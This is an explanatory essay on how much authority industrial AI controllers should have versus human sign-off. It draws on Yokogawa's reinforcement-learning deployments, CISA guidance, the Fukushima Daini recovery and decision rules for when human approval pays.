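A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column that separates it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been setting two important valves by hand to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, maintain quality and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain, snow and sudden temperature changes upset the process. The plant had tried to automate the valves with conventional controllers and with a model-based supervisory controller, but neither worked.

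Yokogawa (2022), the control-system supplier, reports that its reinforcement-learning system controlled this part of the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant then belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

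The 35 days came at the end of an eighteen-month project. Engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the AI learned to control the simulated column. They compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They then tested it on live data and checked whether the process would stay stable, whether the product would meet its specification, and whether experienced operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions.

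According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves before the AI began moving the valves directly. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies prepared a plan for AI malfunctions. During the 35 days of direct control, the operators only had to monitor the column and, by Yokogawa's account, basically did not need to intervene.

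The operators were uneasy at first. In interviews that Yokogawa published, a member of the production team recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The team later came to trust the system, and staff say they have learned from its unusual moves. One of them notes that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time.

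These calls give some support to direct control, because operators who still had to approve each setting might have rejected some good ones that looked strange. But a strange setting can also be a mistake, and the calls do not show that the operators could tell the difference.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after a field test of almost a year. The companies report that it eliminated off-specification product and cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the steam figure covers only the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. The companies give no margin of error and do not say whether they adjusted for the weather or the production rate.

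The 40 per cent figure for steam combines several effects. The AI replaced manual control, could move both valves together and controlled the column without interruption, whereas operators had to leave it to deal with other alarms. The companies publish no steam figure for the stage when operators typed in the AI's settings. Because the same AI proposed the settings in both stages, comparing them would have shown how much of the effect came from removing the person.

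One staff member puts the system's reliability at 100 per cent, and the companies say they observed no problems during the year-long test. That is encouraging, but one year on one column cannot rule out rare failures. If serious failures happened at random once a year on average, about 37 per cent of years would have none.

The two accounts also differ on how well the AI handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, one of the AI's strengths was that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later customer account says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would still have worked but the engineers chose to improve it. Even so, the year of operation is weaker evidence for an unchanged model than the announcement suggests.

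Yokogawa says the technology can control valves directly, enter set points for existing controllers, or only suggest set points to operators. With the last option, a customer can get better predictions and still have a person approve the set points.

### Several controllers at a gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm in a larger application. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI controllers now run the unit that removes acid gases, chiefly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, which absorb the acid gases, and uses steam to clean the solution for reuse. Too little steam leaves acid gas in the solution, while too much wastes energy.

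Yokogawa again trained the AI on a simulator and assessed its reliability before connecting it to the plant's control system. According to *AI agency*, a trade press article in Engineer Live, the engineers tested how the controllers responded to disturbances and behaved near the plant's limits. They then introduced direct control in three phases, one part of the unit at a time, and left the existing safety functions and interlocks intact.

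Yokogawa reported early results of 10 to 15 per cent lower amine and steam use, about 5 per cent lower power use, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. It published these figures before a detailed evaluation was complete and did not state the period they cover or the baseline. The Aramco executive quoted in the announcement praises the project but gives no numbers, and Engineer Live repeats Yokogawa's figures without independent measurements.

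The fall in manual interventions suggests that operators had often been correcting the old controls. Some of the saving may therefore come from replacing those corrections, and some from coordinating parts of the unit that used to run separately. Without a baseline, nobody outside the two companies can separate these effects. The reports also don't describe a period in which operators approved the AI's proposals, so Fadhili provides no direct evidence of how much performance is lost when operators must approve them.

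Yokogawa is also building AI into its standard products. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's CENTUM control system that supports AI control, with sales starting on 19 November 2026. This may make it easier for plants to try direct control without a project as long as the one in Yokkaichi.

### Objectives, limits and the off switch

People still made important decisions in all of these deployments, but they made most of them in advance:

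| Deployment | What the AI tries to achieve | Who or what limits it | How people stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Low energy use for cooling | Operators' limits, checked again on site | Operators can leave AI control at any time |
| Two commercial buildings | Low energy use in the chiller plant | Limits agreed with the building managers | The building system can switch back to Trane's rules |
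| Yokkaichi column | Good product, a steady level, maximum use of waste heat | A target range for the level; existing interlocks | Staff can stop the AI and return to ordinary operation |
| Fadhili gas plant | Efficient removal of acid gases | Existing safety functions and interlocks | Operators still intervene, though less often |

Choosing the objective takes knowledge of the process. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, which helped to develop FKDPP, calls the design of the score the key to reinforcement learning. A score that covers only part of a plant can lead the AI to the wrong action. In one of the commercial buildings, the software sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than Trane's rules would have. This used more power in the towers but let the chillers run more efficiently, so the plant used less overall. A score based on the towers alone would have discouraged the change,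 and an operator who watched only the towers might have refused it.

Limits were harder to write down. In the commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues had to work with 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. The software could never break a limit on its actions. Keeping conditions within their limits depended on predictions, so the building managers tolerated small breaches.

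The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance, because nobody had asked them to before. Some of the limits they set conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own controller also broke them, and the engineers had to revise them with Trane. A person who approves individual proposals can apply their knowledge of what is acceptable without writing it down.

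This work takes far less time per action than approving 288 rounds a day, but it continues after the AI starts. Luo and colleagues adjusted the limits and fixed the software during the trials. They also did not let the AI decide the order in which the chillers start and stop, because that order can change only every few weeks and its effects last too long for software that was learning from five-minute readings.

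Switching the AI off is useful only if something else can run the plant. Google's data centres fall back on conventional rules, and the commercial buildings fall back on Trane's controller, which had run them successfully on alternate days during the trials. At Yokkaichi, staff say they can stop the AI and return to the normal control system, but an operator then has to go back to setting the two valves by hand, because that system had never managed to control them by itself.

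## The case for keeping a person's approval

The case for keeping human approval starts with the building managers in the commercial cooling trials, who could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance.

Supporters of human approval make four arguments. People know things that the sensors do not measure. They can recognise a situation that nobody modelled. A pause before an irreversible act is a small delay compared with the harm it may prevent. People who make decisions stay informed about the plant and can answer for what it does. All four arguments appear in some form in the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published in December 2025.

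### Knowledge that the sensors miss

CISA advises plants to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, separate vibration or temperature sensors, and voltage readings. On the isobutane column, the useful evidence was the technician's remark about the faulty analyser.

The agencies also want plants to know how many false alarms a system raises compared with the number of real faults. In an invented example, software monitors 1,000 pumps, 10 of which will fail within a month. It detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 20. The maintenance planner therefore receives about 29 repair proposals, about 20 of them unnecessary. A mechanic who can listen to a pump and feel its casing may be able to tell which repairs to cancel. An automated check that reads the same vibration signal as the software probably can't, because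 it has the same misleading evidence.

Some of this knowledge could be supplied to an automated check. If the technician had marked the analyser as faulty in the control system, a simple rule could have blocked every proposal that relied on it. The case for human approval is stronger for observations that nobody expected to need, such as an unusual smell near a pump. It also depends on who approves, because a planner in an office may see only the data that the software has already used.

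### Situations that nobody modelled

In *Industry 4.0*, a conference paper on the social and technical risks of automation, Marzano and Ochoa Siguencia (2021) argue that an automated system can handle only what its designers predicted. They apply this to machine learning too, because human experts define the range of responses the software can choose from. When something anomalous happens, the software may behave unreliably, so designers should always give users a way to take control.

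The AI at Yokkaichi operated valves in ways the operators had not thought of, so a program can find responses that no expert supplied. Arguments for human approval overstate the software's limits if they assume it can only repeat what experts know. But the AI's engineers still chose the measurements it received and the score it optimized. The commercial cooling software was similarly limited by its sensors. It could discard an action when its neural networks predicted different results, but this check could not cover anything that no sensor measured.

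An operator who can take control but doesn't have to approve each action is only on the loop, which is a weaker role than signing off. Requiring approval gives the operator a reason to look at the plant each time a proposal arrives, but an unexpected event may not produce a proposal.

### The recovery of Fukushima Daini

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, people saved the Fukushima Daini nuclear power station in conditions that its designers had not planned for. Three reactors suffered core damage at Fukushima Daiichi, about 10 kilometres away. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a review by the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), covers both stations.

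Daini's four reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March. The tsunami arrived 36 minutes later. The station's design allowed for a wave of 5.2 metres, but the water reached about 15 metres around the main buildings. It disabled most of the seawater pumps that carry away the heat a reactor still produces after it shuts down.

The operators followed their emergency procedures and kept the reactor cores covered by lowering the reactor pressure and injecting water from another system. At three of the four reactors, however, nothing removed heat from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so the pressure there kept rising.

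*The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* (2021), an article based on interviews with the staff, describes how the superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, improvised to restore the cooling. He needed to know the extent of the damage but feared sending people out into a second tsunami. He wrote the time and strength of each aftershock on a whiteboard, which let everyone see that the intervals were getting longer. At 10 pm, with the tsunami warning still in force, he sent four teams of ten to inspect the eight heat exchanger buildings. Only one, which served Unit 3, was undamaged.

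The teams suggested running cables from Unit 3's power supply to the other three reactors, which would have restored their cooling fairly quickly. Masuda refused because an overload could have disabled the station's only working cooling system. His staff instead brought power from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away. About 200 people laid 9 kilometres of cable weighing about 45 tonnes. The job took 36 hours according to INPO and 30 according to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*. It would normally have taken 20 people with construction equipment a month. Cooling returned to Unit 1 soon after 1 am on 14 March, about two hours before the staff would have had to vent steam into the air. All four reactors reached a stable cold shutdown the next day.

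The episode is strong evidence for keeping capable people at a plant and giving them authority to act. It is much weaker evidence for routine sign-off, because nobody at Daini was approving a machine's proposals. Masuda came closest to a sign-off when he refused the quicker cabling plan. He gave that one decision his full attention, after hearing from people who had seen the damage. The operator of the isobutane column receives 144 proposals in a shift, and Masuda's good judgement does not show that she would catch a bad one.

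The recovery at Daini is also not evidence that routine approvals prepare people for an emergency. Takaki Mishima, then the operations manager, says that he and Masuda could judge what the plant would withstand because they had both worked in design. The staff struggled with work that contractors had always done, such as lifting the replacement pump motors off the truck, which they could not do. Staff have since obtained crane and digger licences, and the station holds drills in clearing rubble. Nakanishi (2022), in *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA*, credits the recovery to the staff's ability to make sense of events, an atmosphere in which they could speak up, and communication between groups.

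Daini was also lucky to keep one external power line and most of its control-room instruments, while Daiichi lost nearly all of both. People at Daiichi also improvised, using temporary batteries and fire engines, but at Unit 1 they could not tell whether the emergency cooling was working. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) adds that staff there lacked adequate procedures and training for a long loss of all on-site power. A plant that relies on human improvisation therefore has to protect the instruments and power supplies that people will need, and train them to work when other instruments and power supplies fail.

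### A pause before an irreversible act

CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring a person's approval pauses the action while the plant can still avoid the harm. When there is plenty of time to decide, the delay does little harm. In a fictional example in CISA's guidance, software predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk is that a wrong prediction leads the plant to replace equipment too early. A planner who spends a whole day checking the prediction uses about 3 per cent of the warning time.

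The break-even rule from the cooling example shows how cheap this insurance can be. Approval pays on average if

p > (c × L + w) ÷ (d × K).

Suppose a food factory has finished a batch, and holding it costs €20 an hour. A quality manager takes half an hour to review it, and her time costs €60 an hour. The review therefore costs €40, with €10 for the delay and €30 for her time. A recall would cost €500,000, and she would catch half of the bad batches. On average, her review saves more than it costs if more than one batch in 6,250 is bad (40 ÷ 250,000).

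A person's approval is worth less if she can see little during the pause. If she would catch only one in a hundred bad batches, requiring her approval is worthwhile only when more than one batch in 125 is bad.

A half-hour window to veto the release would also give the manager time to consider it, but if she missed the message, the batch would leave the warehouse. Supporters of approval prefer to require sign-off for irreversible acts because a missed message then only causes a delay. They prefer the veto window when the delay itself would do irreversible harm, as when a leak is spreading.

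### Staying informed and answerable

According to CISA, keeping people in the loop also maintains their training, which is critical in an emergency. The agencies worry that staff who rely heavily on AI will lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and will miss safety information if the AI misses it. Marzano and Ochoa Siguencia write that the more reliable a system is, the less its operators have to do and the less closely they watch it, so designers should keep them engaged.

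Approval engages people only if it requires some thought. Having to compare a proposal with recent temperatures teaches an operator how the column is behaving. If she accepts 144 proposals without reading them, she learns almost nothing, even though the plant's records will show that she approved every one.

The fourth argument is also about responsibility. The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. A sign-off records who approved each decision, however the law treats that approval. CISA wants logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so an investigator can tell which of them acted.

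Recording a person as the approver is fair only if that person could judge the proposal. The agencies therefore suggest that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output. They concede that many AI systems are opaque and that it is unclear whether current tools for explaining them are good enough for industrial use. Without an explanation, an approver can still check whether a set point looks reasonable, but not whether the software chose it on a sound basis.

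### What the nine agencies recommend

CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. They are concerned that AI itself may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control, whereas in the Industry 4.0 argument, the person causes the delay. Adding a person slows the response further, so latency supports their advice only if AI is kept to slower decisions and conventional controllers handle the fast ones.

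The agencies are firmest about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same question can get different answers.

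The statement covers only functional safety, which is what "safety" always means in the guidance, so an LLM could still draft a maintenance order or suggest a schedule. The agencies expect companies to use LLMs mostly on business networks, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. The hallucinations they point to also make a sign-off less reliable when it depends on an LLM. If the same model proposes an action and writes the summary that the operator reads, false information may mislead her into approving it.

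The agencies ask for a person's approval of only some decisions. Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in. On the isobutane column, for example, the optimiser might be free to choose purity set points between 96 and 98 per cent. An operator would have to approve anything outside that range, and any change while two analysers disagreed by more than 0.3 points. She might then see two or three proposals in a shift instead of 144. The agencies also want thresholds at which the plant switches from AI back to conventional automation or manual control.

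The guidance is voluntary, so plants can ignore it, and it does not override existing law. A press release from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarizes the advice as putting a human in the loop for "critical decisions", but neither text lists which decisions are critical. The guidance also reports no measurements comparing plants with and without human approval. It is useful as the shared judgement of agencies that deal with attacks on infrastructure, and as an indication of what a cautious plant might do. BP and several suppliers of network and security products contributed to the guidance.

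### Industry 5.0 as an answer to full automation

Security agencies worry about failures and attacks, while the European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021), a policy brief by Breque, De Nul and Petridis, challenges the goal of automating as much as possible. They argue that in its first ten years Industry 4.0 focused on using digitalisation and AI to increase efficiency and flexibility, and paid less attention to its original principles of social fairness and sustainability. They say industry should also be human-centric, sustainable and resilient, and they would ask what technology can do for people before considering how to use it.

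This responds directly to the premise that every company should aim for the highest stage of a maturity scale. A factory could reach that stage and still treat its workers badly. The European Commission has since supported an alternative, a prototype tool presented in March 2026 that lets companies assess themselves against the three aims.

In their brief, Breque and colleagues call on companies to adapt technology to workers instead of the reverse, and to involve workers closely in designing and introducing new systems, including AI. They also want companies to treat workers as an investment and protect their privacy, autonomy and dignity. One of their examples is Factory2Fit, a research project that built a virtual factory where workers could test and develop ideas for the production process. They report that early results were positive for both productivity and well-being, but give no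 figures.

None of this gives workers a right to approve the machine's decisions. Neither the definition of Industry 5.0 nor the account of the worker's new role lists any decisions that a person must make. Workers should be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision and object if it violates their dignity, but both can happen after the decision has taken effect. The brief also favours automating dangerous work, citing 3.3 million non-fatal accidents and more than 3,500 deaths at work in the EU in 2017.

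A plant could therefore let AI control a column directly and still meet most of these demands, if its operators had helped design the system and were better off with it. Breque and colleagues call Industry 5.0 an "open and evolving concept" and present it as a complement to Industry 4.0. Industry 5.0 gives companies reasons to ask operators where approval is useful, but does not specify where that is.

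### Where people keep the final say in 2026

Aker BP is building Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, with production due to start in 2027. Its staff will run three platforms, two of them normally with nobody on board, from an onshore control room in Stavanger. Koch, a vice president at the supplier Siemens Energy, describes the project in the trade magazine POWER. The two companies are developing systems in which AI will alert operators to anomalies, rank possible actions and draw up shift plans.

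Koch's general rule for industrial AI is that "human operators retain final authority". A shutdown or start-up at sea involves pumps and compressors that depend on one another, and he writes that a plant can lose up to a week of production from one misstep. He also wants people to be able to trace and verify every decision, and he considers software unacceptable in a process plant if it gives a slightly different answer each time.

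Final authority could mean approving each action or only being able to override it, and Koch does not specify which. The long-term aim for Yggdrasil is a high degree of autonomy, including start-up at the press of a button. An operator who presses that button approves a whole sequence at once, and the software handles the individual steps. The argument from human senses is also weaker for these platforms, because an operator in Stavanger cannot hear a bearing or smell a leak at sea. The field is not yet producing, so there is evidence of what its builders intend but not of how well the arrangement works.

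Finnish companies are similarly cautious about the networks that connect their industrial equipment. They use AI to help monitor networks, identify problems and plan changes, but want people to make the decisions, according to a market survey by the IT supplier Advania, reported by the Finnish technology news site ETN. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, says that companies first want to know what the AI proposes to do, why, and at what risk. Staff then make the change themselves or let the AI carry it out. Lindfors knows of no Finnish site where AI changes the operation of an industrial network without human approval.

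The survey is weak evidence, since ETN gives neither its sample size nor its method, and Advania sells network services. It also concerns changes to networks, so it cannot show how Finnish plants handle set points or product releases. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, surveyed organisations critical to the country's security of supply. Its *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026) reports that 90 per cent used AI, but only 28 per cent thought they knew enough about securing it. According to Traficom's detailed results, *Laajat tulokset* (2026), 29 per cent of the users, or about 14 of the 54 organisations that responded, applied AI to uses critical to their core business. Those uses may still require a person's approval, so the figures do not contradict Lindfors.

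Lindfors says that in many critical networks, an expert cannot make a change until a second expert has checked it. He wants similar control over AI, and a plan prepared in advance for undoing any change that goes wrong. He would have companies start with tasks whose consequences they can contain, and automate the reversal of bad changes where possible. If that works, he expects them to loosen the limits step by step, and later to let AI simulate a change before making it.

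## The case for dividing authority by risk

Lindfors proposes that companies start using AI in industrial networks on contained tasks and loosen the limits on it step by step, rather than have people approve every decision or automate everything. Many writers on industrial AI also reject both of those options. They want a person to approve decisions that are high-stakes, hard to undo or unfamiliar, and they would let software handle the rest under automated checks.

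Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* argues against universal approval. It describes an AI system that reviews production plans overnight and has a long queue of recommendations ready by morning, none of them carried out because each needs a signature. An employee who faces hundreds of recommendations delays the good ones and may stop examining any closely. The article also criticises manufacturers that would hand over authority merely because the software can accept it.

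An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions itself. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities. A plant can therefore buy very capable software and still require human approval for most of its actions.

### Tiers by consequence and novelty

Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, proposes three tiers for AI on the plant floor. The middle example below is invented:

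| Tier | Proposals | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Low risk, and similar to many that went well | The software acts | Reordering a spare part within set stock limits |
| Pause | Moderate risk, or somewhat unusual | The software records its reasoning and waits briefly for a quick confirmation | Moving a repair to another shift |
| Escalate | High risk, or very unusual | A person reviews the proposal before anything happens | Stopping a line after an out-of-specification sensor reading |

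Panigrahi doesn't specify what happens if nobody confirms a decision in the middle tier, so the tier could be a sign-off or only a veto window. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for AI agents in finance, puts the two on separate levels. A plant likewise has to choose between them for each kind of decision.

The same action can also belong in different tiers at different times. Manufacturing Today points out that shutting down a machine does little harm if workers are changing it over anyway, but can be disastrous when timing is critical. Each tier therefore has to specify conditions as well as actions. Leonor Marques of the software supplier Critical Manufacturing wants manufacturing execution systems to provide information about those conditions, because sensor values alone don't show which product a line is making.

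Governments have begun to recommend tiers too. In January 2026, Singapore published guidance on AI agents that a ministry press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls the first of its kind. According to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the guidance advises companies to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and to regularly audit whether that oversight still works.

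Tiers may also improve the remaining approvals. Panigrahi claims that beyond a certain number, extra checkpoints make a plant less safe. Suppose software makes 200 proposals in a shift, and 1 per cent of them are bad. A bad one costs €50,000 among the 20 most important proposals and €500 among the other 180. If the operator reviews only the important 20 and stops 60 per cent of the bad ones, she prevents an average of €6,000 in losses per shift. If she has to review all 200 and, being less attentive, stops only 20 per cent, she prevents about €2,200. Panigrahi gives no measurements of how much attention falls as reviews increase, and his company sells software to manufacturers.

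### Management by exception

Under management by exception, software handles routine cases and a person decides the unusual ones. Whether a case counts as an exception depends on its particular circumstances, whereas tiers are based mainly on the kind of action. Drug makers review batch records this way, concentrating on departures from the norm.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation, so designers should define the conditions that trigger intervention. In a plant, these might be contradictory readings from two sensors, a reading outside the usual range or a conflict between production and maintenance.

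It is difficult for an automated system to ask for help early enough without asking too often. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on this problem, in which 100 participants wrote agents to run a simulated power grid in five-minute steps while an opponent program disconnected lines. An agent could raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its actions.

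Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention budget. The budget held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 a day, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before raising another alarm. An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a grid failure, which would give an operator time to study the problem. The ideal was 35 minutes. An alarm 45 minutes ahead in the right part of the grid earned 60 points out of 100, and an agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm.

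This scoring discourages both silence and constant alarms. However, the competition represented the operator only as a number, so its results can show how well agents time their requests but not whether a real operator would have prevented the blackout.

### A rule for when approval pays

Plants still need a way to decide which proposals deserve a person's time. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared people and automation by their expected value in detecting failures. Their method uses how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what right and wrong decisions are worth, and how common failures are. The same approach gives a rule for sign-off. Approval pays on average when

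p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × (f × G + D).

The letters have these meanings, some of which differ from those in the rules for the moulding line and the cooling system:

| Letter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposal is bad | To be found |
| h | Share of bad proposals that the approver stops | 0.6 |
| L | Loss from a bad proposal | €50,000 |
| c | Cost of the review | €20 |
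| f | Share of sound proposals that the approver wrongly rejects | 0.05 |
| G | Gain from a sound proposal | €200 |
| D | Cost of delaying a sound proposal | €30 |

The left side is the average loss the approver prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the harm from delaying every sound proposal and rejecting some of them. The rules for the moulding line and the cooling left out the harm from wrongly rejecting proposals.

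Suppose software proposes changes to a batch recipe, and a bad change ruins a batch worth €50,000. If p is the probability that a proposal is bad, each review prevents p × €30,000 of losses on average and costs €20 + (1 − p) × €40. The two are equal when p is about 0.002, or one bad proposal in 500. If one proposal in 100 is bad, each review prevents an average of €300 in losses and costs about €60. If only one in 1,000 is bad, it prevents €30 for about the same cost.

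Quality engineers use a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes W. Edwards Deming's version: a factory should test every part if the defect rate exceeds the cost of a test divided by the cost of a later repair. In Deming's example, a television maker could test a circuit for $0.30 or repair a finished television for $30, so testing every circuit saved money only if more than one in 100 was defective. Only about one in 6,700 was, but the company tested them all, wasting almost $18 for every 60 circuits.

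Deming's rule assumes that a final test catches every defect before the product leaves, but many plant decisions have no later check that would catch a mistake. The rule also requires a stable process, so the factory must keep testing some parts to confirm that the defect rate has not changed. For the same reason, a plant that stops requiring human approval for a class of proposals needs to keep checking a sample of them.

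### Rare and severe losses

The break-even rate falls almost in proportion to the loss. With the other values unchanged:

| Loss from a bad proposal | Approval pays if more than this share is bad |
|---|---|
| €500 | 1 in 6 |
| €5,000 | 1 in 51 |
| €50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| €500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| €5 million | 1 in 50,000 |

The average loss from a bad proposal can depend almost entirely on accidents the plant has never had. Suppose the recipe software makes 20 proposals a day, and 1 per cent are bad. Of the bad ones, 99 in 100 waste €500 of material, but one in 100 wrecks a reactor and costs €5 million. The average loss per bad proposal is then about €50,500, and approval gains the plant about €240 per proposal if the approver catches both kinds equally well.

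A wrecked reactor would occur about once in 10,000 proposals, so the plant has a nearly even chance of avoiding one in its first year. An engineer who estimated L from the records of such an accident-free year would put it at €500. At that figure, approval would seem worth its cost only if more than one proposal in six were bad, so he would confidently drop it. The estimate of L therefore has to include accidents that engineers consider possible, even if none appear in the records. If the engineers can identify the few recipe changes that could damage the reactor, they can require approval for those and automate the rest.

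Expected value is an average, so it is a poor guide when a single loss could injure someone or close the plant. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. For instance, a plant could require approval for any action whose worst plausible loss exceeds a fixed limit, however unlikely that loss is.

### Deferring when confidence is low

Tiers apply one average risk to a whole class of proposals, which can hide a few risky ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the recipe proposals have a 4 per cent chance of being bad, and the rest have a 0.02 per cent chance. The average is about one in 1,000, so the rule would automate the whole class. If the software can pick out the doubtful 2 per cent, reviewing only those proposals gains more than €1,100 per review.

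C. K. Chow worked out the mathematics of this choice for character recognition in papers of 1957 and 1970, using a reject option that lets a program decline to answer. Hellman and Raviv state the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). The program should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. In a simple case from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, so the program should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure.

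Chow assigned a fixed penalty to each rejection and did not model what happened to the rejected case. Applying this approach to sign-off in effect assumes a perfect approver, with h = 1 and f = 0. Under that assumption, the break-even rate in the recipe example falls from one in 500 to one in 1,000.

Research on learning to defer also accounts for the person's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one function to make predictions and another to decide whether the software or the expert should answer. They show that if all errors are equally serious, the software should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right. The software should therefore keep a doubtful case if the expert is even more likely to get it wrong. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses an objective that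 also penalizes consulting the expert. Without the term for the expert's errors, this objective reduces to Chow's problem.

Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the two functions together. Software trained alone is trained to do well on every case, including those an expert would handle better, and may do worse on the cases it decides itself. They also point out that an expert may have information the software lacks, like the technician who knew about the faulty analyser. They tested their method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, sometimes with simulated experts, so it still needs a trial in a plant.

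Experts also have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each case its own cost of error and divides cases among several experts. If 15 proposals in a shift exceed the break-even rate but the operator can properly review only 10, she should get the 10 where her review is worth most.

In this research, an expert who receives a deferred case decides it afresh, whereas an operator at a sign-off sees the machine's proposal first. The operator may therefore be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. As a result, an h measured on independent decisions could be too high for sign-off.

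### Staged release

In staged release, software first gives advice, then acts within narrow limits, and then within wider ones. Google's cooling system, for example, moved from recommendations to direct control within a restricted range.

IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI* describes the same progression in advanced process control, the model-based layer above the basic controllers. In the 1970s, engineers used slow simulations to help them choose set points. From the mid-1980s, the software made live recommendations, and operators at first overrode most of them. In the 1990s, it could change some settings within narrow bounds, and engineers discovered that the models drifted and needed constant maintenance. The software now runs around the clock on thousands of units, and operators can still override it. The article says the whole process took almost 30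 years.

An industrial AI supplier sponsored the article. The real history was less orderly, since Texaco's computer was already directly controlling a refinery process in 1959. The lesson about drift still matters because a good record can go out of date.

Suppliers of newer AI disagree about how ready it is to act on its own. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, describes a Honeywell pilot at Borouge's Ruwais site in which an AI agent corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight. The article comes from Honeywell and gives no success rate. HighByte sells an agent that configures industrial data connections in manual, assisted or autonomous mode. Its chief technology officer says of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it," in IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, which HighByte sponsored.

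### The record that earns each step

The break-even rate gives a target. Before a plant removes approval, it should have good evidence that p is lower than that rate. If the true rate of bad proposals is q, the chance of n sound ones in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a rate of one in 500, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 1,500 proposals. A run of 1,500 without a bad one therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. Larger losses require much longer runs:

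| Loss from a bad proposal | Sound proposals needed in a row | Time at one every five minutes | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 150 | Half a day | 5 months |
| €50,000 | 1,500 | 5 days | 4 years |
| €500,000 | 15,000 | 7 weeks | 41 years |
| €5 million | 150,000 | 17 months | 410 years |

Within days or months, a machine's record can justify giving it authority over frequent decisions, but it can never justify authority over a daily product release with a large possible loss. Narrow limits reduce the possible loss from each mistake, so they require a shorter record than wide ones. If the first stage allows only changes that could cost €5,000 at most, 150 sound proposals may be enough to start it.

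These figures assume that the proposals are independent and that conditions stay the same. Engineers can learn little about January from a run of 1,500 proposals in five days of July weather. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine learning in safety-related systems such as self-driving cars, estimates failure rates separately for different situations. A plant could likewise keep separate records for start-up, steady running and each product grade.

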